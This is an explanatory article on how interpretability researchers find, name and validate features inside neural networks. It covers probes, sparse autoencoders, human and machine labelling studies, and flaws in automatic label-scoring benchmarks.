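# How to Check That a Concept Found Inside an AI Model Is Real and New

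## Finding, naming and calling a concept new

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a program that uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input (a sentence, a chess position, a stretch of DNA) into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. No programmer writes the resulting rules, and nobody can simply read them off the weights. Interpretability researchers therefore examine the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, look for signals that rise and fall with something recognisable, and give those signals names such as "truth" or "protest". Occasionally they propose that a signal stands for a concept that people did not have. A name may describe what the network tracks, a simpler pattern that goes along with it, or only what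 the researcher hoped to find.

### Internal states, probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer is the network's internal state there, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes as a long list of numbers "without a clear meaning". Each number is the output of a single neuron. In the usual account, given by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, a paper on what interpretability tools are good for, one neuron in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look at directions, which are weighted sums over many neurons.

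Here, a feature is any numerical signal inside a model that is stronger on some inputs than on others, whether a neuron, a direction or a unit of the kind described below. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and they specify it with a description in ordinary language. A label is the wording somebody attaches to a feature, and it is supposed to connect the feature to a concept.

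One way to find a feature is to train a probe. To test whether a language model's internal state carries the information that a name belongs to a basketball player, a researcher labels a set of names yes or no, runs them through the model and records the internal state *h* for each. The researcher then fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the sum *w*·*h* + *b* is high for players and low for everyone else. If the sum also separates names that weren't used in the fitting, the internal state carries the information in a form that simple arithmetic can recover. The weights *w* are a direction, and that direction is the feature. A probe needs labelled examples, as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) points out, so it can only find concepts the researcher already has in mind.

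A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to copy the first network's internal state *x* by way of a longer list *z*, most of whose entries must be zero. In one common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *x̂* is the copy. The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises large totals in *z*, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Another version simply keeps the *K* largest entries and wipes the rest. Either way the SAE ends up rewriting each state as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary, and each entry of *z* is a feature. The hope behind the method is that a whole body of text may involve a great many concepts while any one sentence involves only a few.

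The result is a long list of numbered features without names. A person can name a feature by comparing inputs on which it is strong with inputs on which it is weak, then writing down what the strong ones share. There are too many features for people to name them all, so language models do this too. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a feature labeled "Protests or actions of dissent" activates on news headlines including "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest" and "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?" The second headline does not contain the word "protest", which is some evidence, though not much, that the feature is more than a word detector. "Political discontent" would also cover both headlines, as would several other phrases. Researchers score such labels, usually by how well they predict the feature's strength on other texts.

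### Five claims in one sentence

The statement "The network has discovered a new concept, X" combines five claims: that the feature is not an artefact of the method, that the label X fits it, that the model uses it, that people did not already have the concept, and that the concept is true of the world. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true when another is false.

An SAE returns features whatever its input, so a feature it finds may be an artefact. The natural check is to run the same procedure on a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed concept cannot be present, such as a network whose weights are still random. If the procedure finds equally persuasive features there, they are persuasive because of the data or the procedure, not because of anything the network learned.

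Checking whether a label fits means testing it on inputs. The rival explanation is usually a surface pattern, a simple property such as a word or a position that occurs with the concept but is distinct from it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, calls for two checks. The first uses contrasting examples from held-out data, meaning data used neither to find the feature nor to write the label. For the protest feature, these would be headlines about dissent in unusual vocabulary, and headlines that use the usual vocabulary without dissent, such as one about a marathon that brings people onto the streets. The second check is whether the label distinguishes the feature from neighbouring ones. If the SAE also has features for strikes and riots, a description that predicts all three equally well does not identify any of them. With a probe, surface patterns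 alone might reach the same score, so one also has to measure the score they reach, called the floor.

Saying that a model uses a feature is a causal claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that saying a feature "controls" a capability is also a causal claim, which a correlation cannot support. The standard evidence is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the feature inside the model and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. Even this evidence can mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes four properties that do not imply one another: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". A probe may read a quantity that later layers do not use. A component may be assigned much of the credit for an answer because it matters for fluent text in general. Changing an activation may change the output regardless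 of what the activation represents.

Changing a model's output by adding a feature does not show that the model normally relies on that feature. A toy model from the survey of sparse autoencoders illustrates this. It has three internal numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. On input A the numbers are (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On input B they are (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. Suppose a researcher picks out the direction (1, 1, 0). A scores 2 along it and B scores 0, so the feature distinguishes the two inputs. Adding it to B's state raises the output to 1, the same as on A. But A's output comes entirely from the third number, which the direction leaves out. The intervention worked through the second number, which is normally zero on both inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, states the general rule that a description can be consistent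 with the model and still identify something that is only correlated with the cause.

To show that people lacked a concept, researchers have to look outside the network and search what people have written or know. They also have to measure the world to show that the concept is true of it. If a feature suggests that headlines about protest attract more readers, for example, the test is to label fresh headlines by whether they are about protest and count the clicks. Peng and colleagues observe that the activations are no longer needed at that point.

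Some claims about a concept can be true while others are false. A language model trained on eighteenth-century chemistry might well have a feature for phlogiston, the substance that burning was once thought to release. The feature could be real, its label exact and the model's use of it consistent, even though phlogiston does not exist. Similarly, a network that reads X-rays might rely on a mark left by the scanner at one hospital, where the sicker patients happen to go. That feature would also be real and in use, and perhaps nobody had noticed the mark before, but a doctor could learn nothing about disease from the mark.

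### The 2-4-6 task

Of the five claims, the fit of the label suffers most from a researcher's own habits of mind, which psychologists described long before anyone was labelling features. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other triples, with their reasons. After each triple, he told them whether it conformed. They were to announce the rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

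Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. Suppose a student suspects the rule is "numbers going up by two" and tries 8-10-12, then 20-22-24. Both get a "yes", as will every other triple that goes up by two, because the true rule requires only that the numbers go up. A "no" doesn't necessarily help either. The triple 6-4-2 gets a "no", but "going up by two" predicts that too. The student can refute the suspected rule only with a triple that breaks it and still gets a "yes", such as 2-4-7. Students who were right the first time tried an average of 1.79 triples that clashed with their stated reasons for every one that agreed, and they announced their rule after an average of eight triples. Students whose first rule was wrong tried an average of 0.24 clashing triples for every one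 that agreed, and they announced it after an average of fewer than four.

Three students made a mistake much like one that occurs in naming features. When told that their rule was wrong, they gave the same rule in different words and apparently thought it was a new one. Wason compares this to magic, where a failed spell can always be blamed on the wording.

Psychologists came to call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this diagnosis too harsh. They argued that people follow a "positive test strategy", examining cases where they expect the property or know it to be present. This is often sensible. By their analysis, if the guess covers about as many cases as the true category does, and the category makes up a share *p*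 of all cases, then testing a case that fits the guess is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to expose an error as testing one that does not. For a condition that affects one person in a hundred, the factor is 99, so looking for healthy people in the supposed risk group is a better test than looking for patients among everybody else. The strategy breaks down when the guess is the wrong size, and Wason had designed his task so that the natural guesses would be far too narrow.

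Reading only a feature's strongest examples can easily produce a label that is too narrow or too broad, even though most features are weak or silent on most inputs, which might seem to be the favourable case. Imagine a feature that responds to any rising triple, in a network whose data happen to contain mostly consecutive even numbers. Its top examples might be 2-4-6, 8-10-12, 14-16-18 and 20-22-24. "Consecutive even numbers" fits them all, and may well fit a longer list of top examples too. Testing 1-17-23 (a triple tried by a student who solved Wason's task) would show that this label is too narrow, because the feature responds strongly to a triple that doesn't fit it. The same test would also reveal a label that is too broad. If the label were "rising numbers" but the feature responded only to consecutive even ones, the feature would be silent on 1-17-23 even though the triple fits the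 label.

The parallel with Wason's students is inexact because they chose triples based on their guess, whereas someone reading top examples chooses inputs by how strongly they activate the feature. In Klayman and Ha's scheme, this is a test on known targets. Such a test can in principle show that a label is wrong, because a strong example may not fit it. But if somebody wrote the label from those same examples, they can no longer show that it is wrong. A list of strong examples, however long, also cannot include an input that fits the label but does not activate the feature.

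### Wishful mnemonics

The name a researcher gives a concept can also mislead. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". McDermott wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He called such names wishful mnemonics, and suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

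An SAE feature is at first identified only by a number, which researchers then replace with a descriptive label. Once feature 34 is called "the protest feature", a strong response to a headline about a marathon looks like an exception, when under the number alone it would be evidence about what the feature represents. Projection is the error of taking a label's meaning from the researcher's expectations instead of from the model.

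### New to whom?

Calling a concept new is meaningless without saying what it is new to. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are good at finding "unknown" concepts, but they explain in a footnote that they mean only that the researcher could not have specified beforehand which concept would answer the question. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, so finding that it predicts clicks on headlines might be a discovery, but only of a new connection. In stronger senses, a concept is new if it is absent from a particular database, from the published literature, or from the practice of experts. A concept can be new in one of these senses and not in another. A stretch of DNA can lack a database entry but be described in a thirty-year-old paper, and a chess idea can be in no book but be familiar to every strong player. A single earlier example refutes a claim of novelty, whereas a search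 that finds nothing is evidence only about the places searched, so the claim should name those places.

A new concept is also harder to check than a familiar one. Nobody has labelled examples of it, so there is no data for training a probe or scoring a proposed label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, make the related point that methods with a fixed list of concepts can miss the novel representations a model has learned. A close match between a feature and a database category is strong evidence that the label is right, but equally strong evidence that the concept is not new. A failure to match could mean that the concept is new, that an old concept was badly labelled, or that the feature is noise.

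A label can also hide what is new about a concept, because whoever writes it, person or language model, has only existing words to use and tends to pick the nearest one. If a feature responds to something between protest and complaint, "protest" will fit the strongest examples well enough, but it will leave out the difference, which was the only new thing about the feature. One remedy, suggested by Peng and colleagues' approach, is to write a description of the concept, have others mark fresh inputs using only that description, and compare their marks with the feature's responses. This produces the labelled examples that were missing. It works only if the description is clear enough for two people to apply it in the same way, which is hard to achieve for a concept that has no name yet.

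## People naming features from examples

For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google read the inputs that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. They found clear patterns for many neurons, but when they used different sentences, they found equally clear patterns that did not match the first ones. One example is neuron 221 of the final layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, its strongest inputs included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they included sentences about a planned football stadium, the Battle of Britain and a record contract, all beginning with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described someone pulling out an object, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A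 researcher who saw only the Quora results would have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles, and would have had no reason to doubt it.

### What the annotators saw

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team added a random sample of Wikipedia to these three collections and prepared sets of ten sentences. Each set held the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, the ten that scored highest along a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of the layer's 768 neurons), or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators read each set and noted any pattern shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not which kind of set they were reading.

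| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest along a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across the four collections, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of BERT's neurons, looked as meaningful as the neurons did, even though there is no reason to think BERT computes such sums for some purpose. A persuasive list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a natural unit of the model.

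Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the text collections. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's internal state, so questions, encyclopedia sentences and sentences from novels lie in different regions of the 768-dimensional space. The sentence furthest along a direction in one region may have nothing in common with the sentence furthest along it in another.

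That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The team attributes them to BERT placing similar sentences close together. If a question about a Clapton song lies at the far edge of the Quora region, other questions about songs lie near the same edge and fill up the top ten. The pattern is real, but the direction does not measure it, because moving along the direction from another starting point would not lead to more and more questions about songs. The team tested this explanation by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. These distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for directions without one (0.010). Both numbers are low on a scale that ends at 1, so the result supports the explanation but does not show that it accounts for most of the effect.

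Some directions kept a meaning across all four collections. The team sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for about 2% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce.

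A direction can therefore track something within one collection and not outside it, so held-out examples from the same collection may not reveal that its name is wrong. For example, if somebody names neuron 221 "questions about songs" and tests the name on Quora questions they had set aside, it may well pass. They would need to test it on sentences from other sources to find the mistake.

### Pool table or horse

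The same thing happens with images, even when nobody is reading examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and named its neurons with Network Dissection, which needs images where people have already marked the objects. The procedure compares where a neuron is active with where each object appears, and names the neuron after the object that overlaps best. They ran it on two collections of such images, one of 19,733 and one of 10,103.

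Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the two image collections. Neuron 239 was named "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other, and neuron 384 was named "washer" and then "bicycle". Some names barely changed, such as "plant" and "potted plant". One possible reason for the differences is that the procedure returned the best available name even when it fit poorly. Neuron 239's overlap scores were only 0.069 for "pool table" and 0.171 for "horse", out of a possible 1. The available names also depended on the images. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of one collection and 0.5% of the other.

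Probes were no more stable when Ramaswamy and colleagues trained them for 32 concepts on each collection. The probes separated images with a concept from those without it reasonably well, but the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (identical directions would score 1).

### The examples or the person?

Nearly half of the names changed in a procedure that involved no human interpretation, so the examples alone can cause a large error. The BERT table gives some idea of how much error the annotators added. They reported a pattern in 84% of their individual verdicts on the neurons' sets and 33% of those on the random sets. The 33% probably overstates how often they imagined a pattern, since some subjects are common on a site like Quora and ten random questions may really share one. The six annotators also differed a good deal,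 recording averages of between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction they examined.

People do see patterns that aren't there, but the annotators mostly read the top sentences correctly. They were right that the Quora questions were about songs. Their mistake was to infer from ten sentences about songs that the neuron represents songs, and reading the sentences more carefully would not have prevented it.

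In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) collected data that can be used to check whether people feel unsure when they name a feature badly. They recruited about 440 people online and kept the 377 who passed practice trials and attention checks. The features came from SAEs trained on six image-recognition networks. For each feature, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly, heat maps showing where in each image it was active, and an artificial image generated to activate it as much as possible. In one experiment, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the other, they clicked on the spot in a new image where they expected the feature to be active.

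The team scored the descriptions without using the confidence ratings. They measured plausibility with CLIP, a network that can compare a text with an image, by checking how well a description matched the active parts of the nine images. They measured agreement by how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, with an average rating of 3.68. Yet DINOv2 came last of the six networks in agreement and in the clicking task, and second to last in plausibility. Participants were slightly less confident, at 3.61, about a network of similar size trained on labelled images, which came first in agreement and in the clicking task. Across the six networks, confidence correlated at 0.34 with plausibility and at 0.30 with agreement, but six networks are too few to show whether the true relation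 is weak or strong.

Colin and colleagues give examples of people being confident but wrong about individual features, but they don't report how often this happened. We can't work out the rate from the averages, because they don't show whether the confident names were the bad ones. "Wrong" here means only that another neural network rated the description a poor match for images the participant had already seen, and this measure can miss a lack of precision. With whole images instead of cropped ones, "stingray" scored as well as "stingray's bulging eyes" for a feature that the team thought the longer phrase described better.

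### Human names against machine names

Language models now write most feature names, so it matters whether people would do better. The company Guide Labs tested this for a library of 33,732 concepts that it had built into a language model of its own. A language model had named the concepts, and the worry was that it might give a fluent name to a heap of unrelated texts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, sampled 100 concepts and listed for each the words that were unusually common in its texts, ranking them by

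P(word | concept) / P(word)

Nine annotators saw only these lists. They wrote 303 names and rated whether the words in each list formed a recognisable concept. They answered yes in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and mostly noise in 17%. Eight annotators then rated how well several candidate names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know who or what had written each name, and never rated their own.

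The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human names 3.50. In a direct comparison, the machine's name beat a human one with probability 0.62. Names borrowed from other concepts scored lower, as they should, averaging 2.72 if the borrowed name had a similar meaning and 2.08 if it came from a nearby entry in the library's classification.

This is good evidence that the machine's names fit the word lists at least as well as human names do, but weaker evidence that machines are better at naming. The machine wrote its names from 50 to 100 short topic tags per concept, whereas people had only the word list. Madsen and colleagues also note that some concepts needed expertise that the annotators may have lacked. More importantly for features, the word lists came from texts that an automatic annotator had assigned to a concept, not from the finished model's activations, so a name could fit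 the list perfectly and still misdescribe what the model computes.

### The case for human labellers

Many features make sense to people. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested themselves on features without having to name them. They looked at five short texts, four that activated a feature to a similar degree and one that did not, and picked the odd one out. Over 56 features from a small language model, they were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They reached 78% with the strongest examples. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. On a smaller set of features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, so they tended to find the same features easy or hard. The clicking experiment, which used images the participants had not seen before, also supports this. Its median scores for the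 six networks ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance.

People also agree fairly well when the categories are broad. Two graduate students in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) sorted 500 features into five types, such as grammatical or semantic, and agreed on 86% of them. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators had the subtler task of judging whether a feature's effect on the output was equivalent to what activated it, shifted from it or unrelated to it. They agreed on 70% of 40 features.

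These figures somewhat overstate how well people understand the features. In the test with five texts, the odd one out activates some other feature, so a vague idea is usually enough to find it. For example, someone who thinks that a protest feature is about politics will still pick out a recipe. People can also pass tests that offer a choice by elimination. In an older test, people see images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it least, and then choose which of two new images activates it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strong images with images from the middle of the ranking, which tell people almost nothing about the neuron. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, presumably by rejecting whichever image resembled the least activating ones.

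Experts who judged a whole set of features gave a less optimistic figure. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to judge machine-written explanations for 16,384 SAE features in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model. Each researcher gave final verdicts by hand on only about a hundred features, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. By these judgments, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained, and about as many had no coherent pattern and so should not be named.

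### What the remedies repair

Blind labelling takes little effort and guards against suggestion. The BERT team did not tell annotators which sets were random, and it needed those random sets to measure how readily the annotators found patterns. It is just as useful to hide the names that other people or a machine have given a feature. In Kim and colleagues' study, one of the three researchers read the machine's suggestions before the examples. For one feature the suggestion was "missing". The researcher looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation, but later saw that phrases such as "citation omitted" did express it. The researcher reversed three verdicts of this kind. The other two researchers read the examples first and showed no such effect, though three people is a small sample.

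A second independent labeller removes much of the individual error. Counting only the patterns that both BERT annotators saw lowers the rate for random sets from 33% to 14%, but the rate for neurons only from 84% to 80%. Both annotators would still have agreed about the songs, because that error came from the examples. Correcting that kind of error requires a second collection of texts rather than more labellers.

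With rare concepts, a few labellers may not even be enough to correct their own errors. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that online raters were wrong about 13% of the time on concepts as clear as "lizard". Suppose that 50 images out of 50,000 show a lizard. One such rater would correctly mark about 44 of them, along with some 6,500 images that have no lizard. A majority vote of three would still wrongly mark about 2,300, even if the raters' errors were independent. The team therefore combines ratings with Bayes' rule. If *k* of *m* raters say yes, each errs at a rate *η*, and the concept has a prior probability *π*, then

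P(present) = *π*(1−*η*)^*k* *η*^(*m*−*k*) / [*π*(1−*η*)^*k* *η*^(*m*−*k*) + (1−*π*)*η*^*k* (1−*η*)^(*m*−*k*)]

If each answer has a 13% chance of being wrong (*η* = 0.13) and 1% of images show a lizard (*π* = 0.01), one yes raises the probability that the image shows a lizard to only about 6%. Three yes answers out of three raise it to 75%.

Weak and middling examples help catch names that are too broad. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to check a name is to show people strongly activating inputs and ask whether the name fits. If a neuron responds only to lizards, "animal" passes this check perfectly. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over all images, so "animal" scores lower because the neuron doesn't respond to dogs or horses. Having three people rate every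 image for a single name would cost about $600. The team therefore uses a cheap model to guess which images matter most to the correlation, shows raters those images more often, and corrects for the uneven sampling. Together with the Bayesian method, this cut the estimated cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720. Paulo and Belrose found that weaker examples are harder to interpret, with accuracy up to 20 points lower on the weakest examples than on the strongest, though still well above chance. If a name fits only the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, that restriction should be stated with the name.

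The most demanding check of a feature's description is to test it on near misses, which are inputs that resemble the feature's examples but do not activate it. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a feature's description and two texts with similar meanings, then decided which text activated the feature. A vague description gives little help with that choice. Many names written by people would probably do poorly on this check. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examines 722 features that people had named by hand, using only 235 different names. Of these features, 101 were called "plural nouns". That name may be true of each of them, but it cannot explain why one responds to a particular plural noun and another does not.

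A researcher in Kim and colleagues' study found a gap of this sort by comparing two features. The first responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It seemed to cover every such word except "state", which had its own feature. Another researcher in the study asked for a way to type in a text and see whether a feature responded, just as Wason's students could test their own triples of numbers.

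## Automatic labelling of language-model features

Language models now usually write feature labels and check them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and then used the label to predict when the neuron would be active.

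### From texts to a label to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a version of automatic labelling for SAE features. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens, and asked a language model to write a label describing what the excerpts had in common. To score the label, they gave it to a language model along with new excerpts and had the model predict where the feature would be active.

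In the method of Bills and colleagues, called simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

where *ā* and *p̄* are the averages. Suppose a protest feature has activations of 0, 8, 4, 0, 0 and 0 on the words "Thousands march against new tax law", and the scorer predicts 4, 8, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Both lists average 2. The products of the deviations from 2 add up to 40, and the squared deviations add up to 56 for each list, so the score is 40/56, or 0.71. The scorer found the strongest word but got the second strongest wrong.

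In detection, the scorer has an easier task, which is to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some of the tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. If the excerpt activates the feature, the marked tokens are those where it is active. Otherwise, the software chooses which tokens to mark without regard to the label.

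The usual measure for both is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating excerpts that the scorer accepts and the share of silent excerpts that it rejects. If the scorer accepts 8 of 10 activating headlines and rejects 18 of 20 silent ones, its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. A scorer that always answered "no" would be right about two-thirds of these headlines, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

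### What new excerpts can miss

Testing labels on new excerpts guards against ones that describe a quirk of the excerpts they were written from. However, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a widely used labelling program used the same random seed to draw the excerpts for writing labels and those for testing them, so the labelling model had already seen 10 of every 50 test excerpts.

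Even excerpts that are really new usually come from the same collection of text, so they can't reveal when a label holds only in that collection, as happened with BERT's neuron 221. They also can't show that a feature belongs to the model rather than to one run of the SAE. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in an SAE for GPT-2 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Features of networks with random weights can also score well, as the next section describes.

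A wrong label can also score well because silent excerpts picked at random rarely resemble the activating ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored a label on ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about "2001".

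Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Few labels scored that high. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, and Feldhus and Kopf counted about 1,000. To look for false positives, Huang and colleagues had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. Only 64% of these phrases activated the neuron. To look for misses, they collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label. Only 50% of it did. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and to something in a sentence about Philadelphia.

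This test was strict because it counted any positive activation, however weak. The labels also did far better than chance. The harmonic mean of the two percentages averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the team paired labels with random neurons. But among these 300 labels, the original score did not predict which ones did well (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons that the labels pointed to. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, giving those neurons the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this sort, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measuring which tokens activated them had a much larger effect,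 so the model did use neurons that tracked the relevant words, but the labels were little help in finding them. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to produce the expected answer.

These results are from 2023 and concern single neurons, which Paulo and colleagues later found to score well below SAE features. But SAE feature labels have a related weakness. When they wrote labels from only the strongest excerpts, the labels were concise and specific, but the scorer often failed to recognise weaker excerpts. Labels written from the whole range of activations covered more activations but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A test that uses only strong excerpts would not reveal this difference.

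### Features that skip what they should catch

A label can correctly describe every text that activates a feature even when many other texts that fit the label don't activate it. Someone who studied a "harmful requests" feature with this problem would learn how the model handles only some harmful requests, and might not realize that the feature doesn't activate on the rest.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure how often this happens. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini a set of 15 excerpts that activated the feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They did not give the model the feature's label, because if a text generated from the label failed to activate the feature, either the label or the feature could be at fault. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

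They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features they could test had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (just under 2%) responded to a fifth or fewer.

The generated texts were good imitations of the real examples, so the features had failed to activate on texts that should have activated them. To test this, the team showed people 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating texts and texts made for other features. The annotators did not know which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and called only one of the 62 unrelated.

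The 6% rate may not hold for SAE features in general. The team had to leave out features that were too rare to supply 15 excerpts and those that stopped activating when an excerpt was cut short, which probably favoured simpler features. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more features. A feature can fail to activate on a relevant text because a narrower feature activates instead. SAE training favours activating few features at a time, so a "math" feature may not activate on algebra if there is a separate "algebra" feature.

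Tian and colleagues also noticed in early trials that adding the automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they thought the labels were sometimes too general, so the model wrote texts that fit the label but strayed from the examples.

### A rule that ignores the label

A high score is supposed to mean that the label helped the scorer. But Chen found that on many public test items, a trivial rule that ignores the label can do better than the scorers.

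The items come from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, their labels and test results. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all scored by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 20 activating excerpts and 5 silent ones. The scorers averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that answers "yes" when the middle token is marked and "no" otherwise scored 0.979.

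The cause is how the software cuts the excerpts. It keeps eight tokens on each side of the token where the feature is strongest, so the peak is the ninth of 17 tokens. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the peak, which always includes the peak. The peak was in the middle of 91.3% of the activating excerpts (the rest include cases where a text starts or ends too soon), so the middle token nearly always had a mark. A silent excerpt has no peak, so the software marks tokens at random. But it restarts the random number generator each time, so the marks always land in the same places, which almost never include the middle.

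The number of marks also distinguishes silent excerpts from activating ones. The software put an average of 3.6 marks on a silent excerpt and 1.9 on an activating one, and it used the same number for all of a feature's silent excerpts. A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks on silent excerpts were scattered at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule's result is safer because it doesn't depend on where the marks are.

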